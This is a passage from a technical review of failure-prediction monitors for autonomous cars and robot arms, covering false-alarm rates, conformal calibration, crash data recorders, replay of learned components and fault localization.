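The lead time needed depends on the response. At 14 m/s, the car would cover its 21-metre stopping distance in 1.5 seconds, so an alarm that triggers full braking must come at least 1.5 seconds before the car would reach the pedestrian. The pedestrian stepped out only 1.1 seconds ahead, too late for any monitor that responds only to some sign of a person. A monitor that responds to the low sun could slow the car earlier, but it would also slow the car on many sunny streets where nobody steps out.

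### Why most alarms are false

Because failures are rare on the road, even an accurate monitor is usually wrong when it raises an alarm. Suppose engineers divide driving into three-second windows, and one window in 10,000 comes just before a failure. The monitor raises an alarm in 95% of those windows and in 1% of all others. A million windows would give these counts:

| | Failure follows | No failure follows |
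|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 9,999 |
| No alarm | 5 | 989,901 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are right, or about 0.9%. A million windows is 833 hours of driving, so the car would have a false alarm every five minutes. In general, by Bayes' rule,

share of alarms that are right = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of windows that precede a failure, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. Raising D to 100% would hardly help. For half the alarms to be right, F would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one false alarm in almost nine hours. If engineers made the car ten times as reliable and left the monitor unchanged, only about 0.1% of its alarms would be right.

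AUROC does not depend on how common failures are, so it does not reveal this problem. A monitor can reach an AUROC of 0.92 on test data in which a third of the frames are failures and still raise far too many false alarms on the road.

An alarm that is rarely right can still be useful if responding to it does little harm. The example has about 105 false alarms for each correct one, so even a response that always works is worthwhile only if the failure is more than about 105 times as bad as an unnecessary response. Easing off the accelerator probably meets that condition when the failure is hitting a pedestrian. Full braking in dense traffic may not, because each unnecessary stop could cause a rear-end crash.

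### Novelty, attention and uncertainty

A monitor that detects novel inputs needs only camera images and examples of normal driving, not access to the driving network. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) presented SelfOracle, a well-known monitor of this kind. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. After training on normal driving, the autoencoder rebuilds familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. The signal is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels, smoothed over several frames so that one odd frame does not trigger an alarm.

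SelfOracle sets the threshold by fitting a gamma distribution to the errors from normal driving and taking the value that they should exceed only, say, 1% of the time. In one example, the fitted distribution has shape 15 and rate 392, which gives an average error of 0.038 and a 1% threshold of 0.065.

Stocco and Calzana tested the SelfOracle monitor on simulated cars in darkness, rain, snow and fog, conditions absent from the driving networks' training data. They counted a crash or leaving the road as a failure. Overall, SelfOracle predicted 77% of failures, up to six seconds ahead. For one driving network, NVIDIA's DAVE-2, a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms gave 4.2% in normal conditions but 13.4% in the new ones. Many of the false alarms in the new conditions probably came from scenes that were unfamiliar but that the car handled without failing.

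ThirdEye, a later monitor, uses heat maps from an explanation method, so it needs the network's weights. It turns each map into a score, for example by averaging its pixels, and treats unusual scores as a warning. Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, had already trained a second network to predict steering errors from saliency maps. At small steering angles, this network caught 42% of the errors above five degrees, compared with 18% for a version that used camera images. At the largest angles, both caught 68%. They reported no false-alarm rates, so the version with saliency maps may simply have raised more alarms.

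Other monitors estimate the network's uncertainty. In a deep ensemble, developers train several copies of the network from different random starting weights, and the monitor measures how much their outputs differ. The uncertainty is low if five copies all steer about 2° to the left, and high if their angles range from 10° left to 5° right. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network, which runs many times on the same image with a different random set of neurons switched off each time.

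### A comparison in simulation

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compares these monitors on 265 failures of simulated cars that use DAVE-2. Bad weather or darkness caused some failures, and faults that researchers deliberately introduced into the networks caused others. The table gives averages for alarms one, two and three seconds before the failure. Precision is the share of alarms that were right, recall is the share of failures detected, and F3 combines the two but gives recall more weight.

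| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F3 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 96% | 94% | 94% | 17.7 ms |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 78% | 94% | 90% | 2.5 ms |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 37% | 92% | 76% | 13.6 ms |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 75% | 12.8 ms |
| ThirdEye | 24% | 88% | 66% | About 105 times as long as an ensemble |

The small ensemble is the most attractive choice because it is fast and accurate. The ensemble of 50 needed 1.37 GB of memory, compared with 27.6 GB for SelfOracle and 7.3 GB for ThirdEye. All the monitors became less reliable the further ahead they predicted. The large ensemble's recall fell from 100% at one second ahead to 84% at three seconds, and SelfOracle's fell from 94% to 64%.

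When the faulty networks drove in ordinary sunshine, SelfOracle detected only 57% of failures, presumably because the images looked normal. ThirdEye detected 95%, which is a reason to look inside a network, although it also raised many false alarms.

The precision figures would be much lower on a road, because the test data contain hundreds of failures and only three normal drives for measuring false alarms. Grewal and colleagues also report each monitor at the threshold that worked best in the same test, which overstates the performance of all of them. They had to retrain DAVE-2 to build the ensembles, and they appear to have run these ensembles on recordings of cars driven by other copies of DAVE-2. If so, the ensembles measured how difficult the images were for networks of this type, not how uncertain the driving network was.

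### Whether access to the inside helps

A probe that predicts failure from a network's internal representation can serve as a monitor. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) asked whether such a monitor outperforms one that uses only information visible from outside the network.

They studied two networks on recorded drives. LaneSegNet maps the lanes around the car, and a frame counted as a failure if the predicted lanes that were matched to real ones were off by more than 0.5 metres on average. VAD plans a trajectory for the next three seconds, and a frame counted as a failure if the plan was on average more than 2 metres from the path a human driver took. For LaneSegNet, the outside monitor used features of the predicted lanes, such as their length, curvature and confidence. For VAD, it used the planned trajectory, the driving command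 (such as "turn left") and the vehicle's state, such as its speed. They trained all the monitors on separate data and repeated the VAD test with other definitions of failure. The table gives AUROC.

| Failure | Internals only | Outside information only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane map off by more than 0.5 m | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
| Plan more than 2 m from the human path on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
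| Plan more than 1 m to the side after three seconds | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Final direction off by more than 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Plan within 1 m of another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | Not listed |
| Plan touches the road edge where the human did not | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

For VAD, 24 numbers from outside the network predicted most kinds of failure better than 512 numbers from inside it, although the probes look impressive on their own. Adding the internal numbers to the external ones brought no statistically clear gain. For LaneSegNet, adding them changed the AUROC by −0.014 (95% confidence interval −0.035 to 0.008). Repeating the training with five random seeds gave a change of +0.006 (−0.016 to 0.027). Internals therefore probably add little, if anything, to a monitor of this type.

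A monitor that sees the planned trajectory could have an unfair advantage when the failure is a bad trajectory, so Advani and colleagues included road users and road edges, whose positions the outside monitor never received. Using the system's internals still did not clearly improve failure prediction.

The result depended on combining the outside information. In a test that also counted collisions as failures, all the outside information together scored 0.900, and the probe scored 0.844. The trajectory and command alone scored 0.815, and the vehicle's state and command scored 0.753, so a researcher who compared the probe with only one of these pairs would have concluded that internals were better.

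Some monitors with high scores are also less useful than their scores suggest. The driving command alone predicted errors in direction with an AUROC of 0.795, because such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. On sharply curved paths, every monitor performed close to chance. A monitor that has mostly learned to recognise turns would not help a driver predict which turn will go wrong.

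The audit does not show that internals are useless, because it covers only two networks and fairly simple probes, and no car carried out the plans. A plan to drive straight on at a steady speed looks normal from outside, even if a pedestrian is in the way. The most similar failure in the table is passing within a metre of another road user, which neither monitor predicted well. In simulation, the probe that Cercola and colleagues trained detected obstacles that most of Alpamayo 1.5's planned trajectories hit. A monitor could compare such a probe's output with the plan and raise an alarm when they conflict. However, when Advani and colleagues gave a monitor VAD's internal data on 32 detected road users, its AUROC was only 0.697.

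A developer should first build the best monitor possible from the model's outputs and the vehicle's state, then add the model's internal signals and keep them only if they improve results on the same data. An outside assessor can build the first version without access to the model's weights. Vehicle data can also help find failures before a car goes into service. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri and Stocco (2025) used positions, speeds and turning rates to find near misses in simulations. Varying those near misses exposed 38% more failures than varying moments chosen by SelfOracle.

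### Monitors for robot arms

Vision-language-action models also control robot arms, which fail often enough in tests to give researchers plenty of examples. Three monitors from late 2026 use different inputs, and their developers differed in how well they tested whether the model's internals help predict failure.

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduced VLA-TuG, a probe on the internal representation of a vision-language-action model. They trained it only on the part of each failed run before the failure, so that it would learn the signs of a coming failure and not the appearance of one that has already happened. The probe takes 0.12 milliseconds per step. They scored monitors on the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates up to 40%. Random alarms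 would score at most about 20 out of 100.

VLA-TuG scored 39.0 on skills absent from training. The best version of SAFE, an earlier monitor that also reads the model's internals, scored 30.1, and the best output-only monitor scored 21.5. However, the output-only monitors in this comparison checked only for inconsistent actions, while the strongest monitor in the driving audit combined actions with position and speed. On a real robot with an unfamiliar task, VLA-TuG scored 25.8 and SAFE 25.1, neither much better than chance.

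Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, trained a linear probe on successful runs only to estimate how much of a task remains. The monitor raises an alarm when the robot falls too far behind the usual schedule. On new simulated tasks, it distinguished failed moments from normal ones about as well as ACE, a monitor that uses only the model's proposed actions (AUROC 0.794 against 0.800). On new tasks with a real robot, the progress probe was clearly better, at 0.81 against 0.59.

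*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that estimates the current risk from camera images, then predicts how the proposed action will change it. It does not read the policy's internals. The main measure averages the share of successful runs without a false alarm and a score for catching failures early. A monitor that never raises an alarm gets 0.5. ReAP scored between 0.651 and 0.780 in four simulated settings and beat SAFE in all of them. On a real robot, it scored higher than SAFE on stacking plates and picking up cubes but lower on folding cloth (0.603 against 0.624).

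A monitor without access to the system's internals can thus compete with one that has it, but ReAP isn't a simple baseline, because it contains a large vision network of its own. None of the main experiments in these three studies added internals to the best outside monitor, so it remains unclear how much internals contribute.

Researchers should also include elapsed time as a baseline. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) studied robot runs in which every failure lasted until the time limit. Run length alone separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 1.000, although it gives no early warning. The progress probe's score also rises over time, so part of its success over whole runs may reflect elapsed time.

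### What conformal calibration guarantees

Many of these monitors set their thresholds by conformal calibration, which limits false alarms without assuming any particular distribution of scores. The developer records the highest score in each of n successful runs and sorts these values from lowest to highest. For a false-alarm rate of at most α, the threshold is the value in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

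where the brackets mean rounding up. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs and α = 0.05. This gives k = 19, so the threshold is the highest score in any of the runs. If a new successful run is like the others, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest score. The new run therefore exceeds the threshold with a probability of 1 in 20.

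The calculation requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that changing their order would not change their joint distribution (*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states the guarantee for a whole successful run, so it covers a false alarm at any moment. Scores often change during normal work, so *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses a threshold that varies with time but keeps the same kind of guarantee.

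The guarantee does not cover missed failures, so a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it. The guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of calibration runs the developer might have collected. With 19 runs, there is a 14% chance (0.9¹⁹) that the actual false-alarm rate is above 10%. To guarantee at most one false alarm in 10,000 drives, a developer needs at least 9,999 successful drives.

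Distribution shift breaks the guarantee because new runs are no longer like the calibration runs. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift, changes in the surroundings and operators' behaviour as causes. If a company calibrates its monitor in summer, low winter sun may raise the scores on drives that go well. Intervening can also cause a shift, since a car that slows down after each alarm no longer drives as it did during calibration. The guarantee therefore does not apply in unfamiliar conditions, where a monitor is most needed.

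The effect can be large even without conformal calibration. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set a monitor similar to SAFE to a 5% false-alarm rate on validation data, but the rate rose to 26.5% on unseen tasks.

Podolinsky and colleagues used a stricter method that limits false alarms and late or missed detections together, with 90% confidence. If no threshold can meet both targets, the method returns none, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 experiments, depending on the targets. When it returned a threshold, both limits held on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40–86% of these experiments, compared with at most 21% for ordinary conformal calibration. The comparison favours the stricter method because it leaves out experiments where that method returned no threshold. Still, that result is useful to a developer, who would want to know before deployment that the targets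 are out of reach.

### When the cause changes the response

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated when acting on an alarm is worthwhile for a robot that can stop and start again. Stopping saves time if the run would have failed, but wastes a restart if it would have succeeded. The highest acceptable false-alarm rate is

f* = [p / (1 − p)] × d × s / c

where p is the share of runs that fail, d the share of failures detected, s the saving from stopping a failed run early, and c the cost of a false alarm. In one test, p was 13.7% and d was 87.9%. Measured in restarts, s was 0.09 and c was 1.24. This gives

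f* = 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.09 / 1.24 ≈ 1.0%

The monitor's false-alarm rate was 7.25%, so the robot would have done better without it. Even a monitor that detected every failure immediately would have helped only if its false-alarm rate were below about 3%. These failures only wasted time, and the limit would be far higher if they injured someone.

When the robot instead responded to the same alarms by pausing, releasing the object if necessary and drawing back before continuing, the extra cost fell by a factor of 3 to 13, although no monitor clearly did better than never intervening. For one model, 33 of 66 failed runs contained a moment from which this manoeuvre had a good chance of success, compared with 14 for carrying on. For a weakened version of that model, the manoeuvre had fewer such moments than carrying on, with 41 of 87 failed runs containing one compared with 51. To choose a response,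 the robot therefore needs information about the situation that an alarm does not provide.

VLA-TuG supplies some of this information by predicting the type of failure, such as a bad grasp or a lack of progress. On unfamiliar tasks, its top three predictions included the correct type up to 44% more often than a list of the most common types did. Podolinsky and colleagues suggest preparing for the most dangerous of the three. They demonstrated a few corrections but did not measure how often these succeed. A predicted type is only a partial explanation, because "bad grasp" describes what is about to go wrong but not the cause, which could be glare, a worn gripper or a gap in the training data.

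In the last second, braking is the best response for the car at the crossing, whatever the cause. With more time, the best response depends on the cause. If low sun is making the detector unreliable, the car can slow down until it reaches shade. If the lens is dirty, the car should clean it or stop. If a software update has damaged the network, every car with that update has the same fault, and the company may need to withdraw them all.

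## Recording what an investigator will need

Low sun, a dirty lens or a faulty software update could each make a car drive on towards a pedestrian. An investigator can tell which was the cause only if the car recorded the right data. Most existing recorders show how the vehicle moved and whether a person or the system was driving. An investigator also needs a learned component's inputs, its outputs and the exact software that produced those outputs to find out what the component detected and why it acted.

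### What existing recorders hold

Nearly all new cars have an event data recorder (EDR), usually inside the module that controls the airbags. After a crash, it holds a few seconds of speed, acceleration, pedal and steering data, and the times at which the airbags fired. Skorobogatov and Vertal (2026), in *World-First SEM-based Recovery of Crash EDR Data from the EEPROM*, imaged the electric charge in the memory cells to recover such data from a van's recorder, which had visible holes in its processor and memory chip. The van had braked hard for more than 4.5 seconds before an impact that cut its speed by 20 km/h. The record can therefore survive severe damage, but it does not show what the van was braking for. The memory chip holds 16 kilobytes, about 1/190 of a single uncompressed camera frame.

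NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) extends pre-crash recording in US cars from 5 seconds at two samples per second to 20 seconds at ten samples per second. Manufacturers will phase this in over four years from September 2028, according to the Federal Register (2026). SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) recommends only 5 seconds, on the grounds that no facts suggest a longer recording would change any crash analysis. That reasoning is doubtful for learned components, since the SelfOracle monitor predicted some simulated failures six seconds ahead.

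A crash recorder may also miss a collision with a pedestrian. The US rule requires it to save data when an airbag fires or the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. If a 1500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 14 m/s and carries the person along, conservation of momentum means the car slows to 14 × 1500/1575 ≈ 13.3 m/s. That change of about 2.4 km/h is far below the threshold. Manufacturers can choose a more sensitive trigger, though, and the van's recorder had also stored an earlier event with a change of only 2 km/h.

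United Nations rules add a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). Its purpose, as quoted in Doherty (2021), is to establish the cause of any crash and the status of the driving system and the driver. The version for automated lane keeping mainly shows whether the driver or the system was in control. It stores time-stamped events, such as the system being switched on or off and requests for the driver to take over.

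The new UN rules for fully automated driving go further. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a correction to the draft, proposed in April, that makes camera images mandatory from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it. In February, the expert group had approved definitions for detected objects but had not settled whether the storage must resist fire, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026). The rules will take effect in January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating governments object, according to a United Nations notice (2026).

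Images of the crossing would show that the pedestrian was visible, and the software's list of detected objects would show whether it had registered a person. Neither would show why it missed the pedestrian. Engineers usually have to run the network again on the same input to find that out.

### What to keep for a learned component

| What to record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
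| Sensor data, exactly as the network received them | Whether the pedestrian was visible, and in how many frames |
| Speed, position, route and recent motion | What other inputs the model had |
| Intermediate outputs, such as detected objects, scores and planned paths | Whether the detector missed the pedestrian or the planner ignored a correct detection |
| Commands, and the response of the brakes and steering | Whether the fault was in the learned component at all |
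| Model version and weights | Which network was driving |
| Configuration, such as thresholds and camera calibration | Whether a wrong setting contributed |
| Random seeds, and the time at which each module read its input | Whether a replay matches the original run |
| Monitor alarms and the car's response | Whether the car had a warning and acted on it |
| Actions of remote staff, and what they could see | Whether a person contributed to the decision |
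| A regular signal that the recorder is working | Whether a gap in the data means that the car failed or only the recorder |

In each recording, the car can store a cryptographic hash of the model's weights instead of the weights themselves. A model with 34 billion parameters takes up 68 GB at two bytes per parameter, while the hash takes up 32 bytes and changes if any weight changes. The company can keep one copy of each released version, and an investigator can use the hash to check that a copy matches the version the car was running.

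An end-to-end model may not produce a list of objects, in which case the log will contain only its trajectory and perhaps a reasoning trace. The trace is worth keeping as an output, although the tests described earlier give little reason to trust it as an explanation of the cause. Engineers can recompute the model's internal representation later if the replay works.

The entry for remote staff needs some detail because they can do different jobs. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a British paper from October 2026 that distinguishes disabling a system remotely, monitoring a fleet, giving a car information while it drives itself, and driving it remotely. If a remote assistant wrongly told the car that the road was clear, the investigator has to examine the assistant's screen and training as well as the network.

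### Continuous or triggered recording

A camera with 1920 × 1080 pixels, 12 bits (1.5 bytes) per pixel and 30 frames per second produces

1920 × 1080 × 1.5 × 30 ≈ 93 million bytes per second

or 336 GB an hour. The table gives a rough estimate for a car with seven such cameras.

| Source | Assumption | Data rate |
|---|---|---|
| Seven cameras | As above, uncompressed | 653 MB/s |
| Laser scanner | 2 million points per second, 16 bytes each | 32 MB/s |
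| Radar | Lists of reflections | About 1 MB/s |
| Detected objects and planned paths | 100 objects of 50 bytes and 64 path points of 12 bytes, ten times a second | 0.06 MB/s |

The total is about 686 MB/s, or 2.5 terabytes an hour. Ordinary video compression, at 10 megabits per second for each camera, would reduce the camera data by a factor of about 75. But it changes pixel values, so the network may give a different output when engineers replay the compressed video.

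With triggered recording, the car continually overwrites a short memory and saves it only when an event sets off a trigger. Saving 20 seconds before an event and 10 seconds after it takes about 21 GB, so a one-terabyte drive could hold 48 events. But if the car narrowly misses a pedestrian whom its network never detected, nothing triggers a save. A trigger can also fire too often. OICA and CLEPA's *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) argues that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for recordings that a heavy vehicle has to keep for several months.

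A sensible compromise is to record the small items continuously, which takes about 0.2 GB an hour, and to save full sensor data when any of several independent triggers fires. These could include hard braking, a monitor alarm, a contact sensor in the bumper and a button for passengers. The car should also save some ordinary driving at random. Otherwise engineers might see glare in many recordings of failures but could not tell how much it raises the risk, because they would have no recordings of glare on drives that went well.

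### Replaying a decision

With a complete log, an engineer can load the same weights, feed in the same frames and check whether the network again outputs a plan to drive on. If it does, the engineer can measure anything inside the network that the car did not store, and can edit the frames to test possible causes. Replay should work in principle because a frozen network is a fixed function, but in practice the result depends on more than the weights and the image.

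The log has to record when each module read its input, as well as when the camera took the picture. The detector and the planner often run in parallel, and the planner uses the latest result available. If the detector was slow at the crossing, the planner may have used a result from one frame earlier. At ten results per second, the car travels 1.4 metres between results, so a replay that always supplies the newest one would then give a different plan. Many models also use several past frames, so the recording has to start before the first decision that engineers want to replay.

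The hardware also matters, because a workstation may round numbers differently from the car's computer. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change a decision. If the network brakes whenever its score for driving on is below 0.5, it will brake in the car at 0.4999 but drive on in the workstation replay at 0.5001. Engineers can avoid most such differences by replaying the log on the same type of computer with the same software libraries.

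To reproduce a run of some models, such as Alpamayo, engineers also need the random seed. Without it, they can run the model many times on the recorded frame. If it drives on in 30 of 100 runs, they know that the frame can produce the failure, but they cannot reconstruct the original run.

If the company deletes the old version of the software after an update, investigators can no longer replay the crash. Running the new version on the recorded frames shows whether the update corrected that case, but not what went wrong in the crash.

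Engineers can check a replay by comparing its outputs with the recorded ones. If the detected objects match but the planned path does not, the log is missing something the planner depended on. A company should practise this on ordinary drives before the car enters service, while it can still add missing items to the log.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan listed poor reproducibility and the difficulty of finding root causes among its concerns about end-to-end systems at a UN meeting in October 2026. Japan proposed discussing whether such systems need their own requirements. Better logging can solve most of the reproducibility problem, but finding the cause can remain difficult even after a perfect replay.

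### The ethical black box

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which they called an ethical black box. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard for it. The recorder stores time-stamped sensor data, commands, actual movements and the robot's decisions, ideally with the reasons for those decisions. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest ones.

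The draft leaves too much to the manufacturer. In the records of the robot's operation, the time and a checksum are compulsory, but camera frames, movements and decisions are optional. The robot's version number is optional too. A robot could therefore comply with the draft and leave an investigator with nothing to replay. The checksum uses a non-cryptographic hash, which can reveal accidental damage but gives little protection against deliberate changes, because anyone who alters a record can calculate a new checksum. The document is a first draft for comment, and these faults would be easy to correct.

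*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of such a recorder in one of a series of staged accidents. In February 2024, volunteers acted out a warehouse scene in which a worker called Paul was lifting boxes in a powered exoskeleton. Paul scuffled with a co-worker, who fell and accused him of pushing. Later a box fell on Paul, who said the exoskeleton had stopped responding. Two investigators who had not seen the script interviewed the witnesses and examined the recorder's log, which stored 12 values once per second.

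The investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power, because every value in the log fell to zero at the time of the second accident. They could not determine whether Paul had pushed his co-worker. The log showed no arm movement during the scuffle, but an unplanned fault had kept the muscle sensor readings out of it.

The paper calls the zeros unambiguous evidence of a power loss, but also notes that a broken recorder could produce a record full of zeros. It therefore recommends a "heartbeat", a regular entry showing that the robot is on and working. In this case the organisers had disconnected the power themselves, so the investigators' conclusion was right.

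The investigators also found the muscle-sensor data hard to understand and wanted a tool that could plot or play back the log. They thought they should have read the log before the interviews so that they could ask better questions, but warned that a log can be persuasive even when it records only part of what happened. The trial supports using a simple log to investigate a mechanical failure. It provides little evidence about investigating learned components, because the log contained no camera images and the planned fault was a loss of power.

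### Transparency levels and flight recorders

IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, lets buyers and assessors specify how much information they need. It defines levels from 0 (no transparency) to 5 for each of five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. A city hiring driverless buses could require a high level for investigators and a lower one for the public. The standard makes such requirements testable but does not specify which level a bus needs.

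EASA's guidance for aircraft distinguishes three uses of recorded data. An airline monitors how safely it uses the system, the developer looks for changes such as drift in the inputs, and official investigators examine accidents. One recorder may serve all three uses, but only accident investigation requires memory that survives a crash. That memory should keep its data for long periods without power, and investigators should have the means to find it, read it if it is damaged, and convert the data into a form people can understand.

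Recording should start automatically no later than the AI system does and continue until the system stops. Investigators should be able to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and identify when cooperation between the system and the pilot broke down. This may require recording voices or images of the pilot's actions. The developer should also record the results of monitors that check whether the system's inputs, outputs and confidence are within their limits.

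The runway aid's inputs are camera images. A ten-minute approach recorded by the camera described above would take up about 56 GB, which is a lot for crash-protected memory but not obviously impractical. The guidance on recording does not mention the model's weights, but EASA's separate requirement to trace each version of a model should preserve them.

### Who can obtain the data

Under US federal law, the data in a crash recorder belongs to the vehicle's owner or lessee. Others usually need consent or a court order to get it, with exceptions that include federal safety investigations. The owner of a robotaxi is often the company under investigation. The law covers only the crash recorder, so the company normally holds the camera images and network outputs until an authority or court demands them. California's Vehicle Code goes further than federal law by requiring autonomous vehicles to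 save sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the data must be kept for three years.

NHTSA also collects crash reports from companies that operate automated vehicles, but these do not include the full sensor logs. In 2026 NHTSA asked to reinstate this reporting for three years, with fewer requirements. It is taking comments until 31 July 2027 on topics for new voluntary guidance, which may include data capture, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

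In the European Union, all new cars have needed a crash recorder since July 2024. The recorder must not store anything that identifies the owner or the individual vehicle, and authorities may use its data only for accident research and analysis. EU rules for fully automated vehicles also include in-service monitoring and reporting. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a way to check that a system remains safe on the road. The EU's Data Act gives users of connected products access to the data those products generate, but not to information that a manufacturer derives with complex proprietary algorithms. A manufacturer might argue that this exclusion covers its network's list of detected objects.

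The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risk, not to assign blame. The government can also make data collection and sharing a condition of authorising a vehicle. These powers will matter most once the whole Act is in operation. According to TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, UN rules are likely to require recorders to keep data for a defined period, give authorised people secure access in a standard format, and prevent tampering.

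A right to the data may be of little use if only the manufacturer can read them. Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that investigators may need the manufacturer's help to obtain recorded data and special software to interpret them. UN guidance partly addresses this problem. According to GlobalAutoRegs, DSSAD data must be retrievable through an interface that follows a publicly available standard. An investigator could then download the data without the manufacturer's tool, but would still need documentation to understand any manufacturer-specific codes.

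### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

Full recordings show bystanders' faces and where passengers went. Keeping recordings only briefly, encrypting them and restricting access can reduce the loss of privacy. Blurring faces is less suitable because it changes the network's input and may change the result of a replay. The company could instead keep an unaltered copy for authorised investigators and blur any copy it shares more widely.

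Companies also fear that logs and weights will reveal trade secrets. An investigator can often avoid taking a copy of the weights by supervising a replay on the company's premises, supplying edited frames and receiving only the outputs. The company should deposit a hash of each model with a regulator on release. Otherwise it could run a different version in the replay without the investigator noticing.

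CLEPA, the suppliers' association, warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that excessive recording requirements would needlessly increase cloud storage costs. This is a strong objection to storing 2.5 terabytes an hour, but a much weaker one to keeping 21 GB after a serious event.

A company may also resist recording because the data could help someone sue it. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, point to aviation, where investigators work to prevent further accidents and keep this work separate from decisions about blame. That separation encourages people to speak openly. Encouraging openness is a weaker reason to withhold sensor recordings from a court than to withhold witness statements, since the car records the same images whether or not anyone fears being sued.

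## Reconstructing why a learned component failed

With a good recording and a working replay, an investigator can go from what the car did to why it did it. A sensible order of work is:

1. Fix the timeline, so that every image, output and command has a reliable time.
2. Find the first wrong output, and check that correcting it would have prevented the crash.
3. Replay the run with parts of the scene changed, to find out which of them led to the wrong output.
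4. Trace the fault to the training data, the training run, the design or the operating conditions.
5. Test the proposed fix on similar scenes.

### Fixing the timeline

A car's camera and brake controller may keep separate clocks. A difference of 0.1 seconds between them can make a brake command appear to come before the image that prompted it. At 14 m/s, the car travels 1.4 metres in that time. The investigator can align the clocks by finding an event that both devices recorded, such as the jolt of the impact.

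Next, the investigator marks the last moment at which the system worked normally and the first sign of an error. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl et al., 2026) does this for Volvo's driverless mining trucks. Staff often write the fault report after a truck has stopped, so the reported time can be several minutes late. At the crossing, the investigator must also establish when the pedestrian first became visible, because missing a person hidden behind a hedge is not a detector error.

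### Finding the first wrong output

Many different faults can cause the same visible failure. According to *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), a car that hits the vehicle ahead may have failed to detect it, or a misconfigured control module may never have sent the brake command. In a modular system, perception, prediction, planning and control are handled separately, so the investigator can compare each module's recorded output with what it should have been.

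The earliest abnormal output is a good candidate for the cause of a failure, but it may be harmless. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. A car stayed behind a nearly stationary vehicle although it had room to overtake. The planner's decision looked too cautious, but it was reasonable given the prediction that the other vehicle would get in the way. That prediction was wrong because a filter in the prediction module, written in ordinary code, had discarded the correct trajectories.

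Replacing one output at a time can separate the original fault from its effects. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that substitutes ideal outputs from a simulator and reruns the scene. If the car at the crossing were modular, an investigator could add the missed pedestrian to the detector's results. If the car then braked, the missed detection was decisive. If it still drove on, a later module was also at fault. The tool always identified the right module, and in more than 98% of cases also found the right message among hundreds. It relies on a simulator that has the position of every object, so with a real recording people would have to label the pedestrian's position by hand.

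Zheng and colleagues' own tool, HINT, uses language models to check possible explanations against the recording and then compare the design documents with the code, without running the scene again. HINT identified the faulty module for eight of nine real Apollo bugs. For seven of the nine, its five top-ranked classes (units of code) included the faulty one, compared with five of the nine for a general coding agent. The tests included no perception faults, so they provide little evidence about missed pedestrians. HINT also assumes that one module is mainly to blame. If the detector misses the pedestrian and the planner would have ignored a correct detection, correcting either output alone does not change the outcome.

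### Why this step is harder for end-to-end models

The car at the crossing has an end-to-end model, so there may be no list of objects for the investigator to check or replace. The investigator can see that the image was clear enough and the trajectory was wrong, but no specification defines what the model's intermediate values should have been. Zheng and colleagues exclude such models from the scope of their method.

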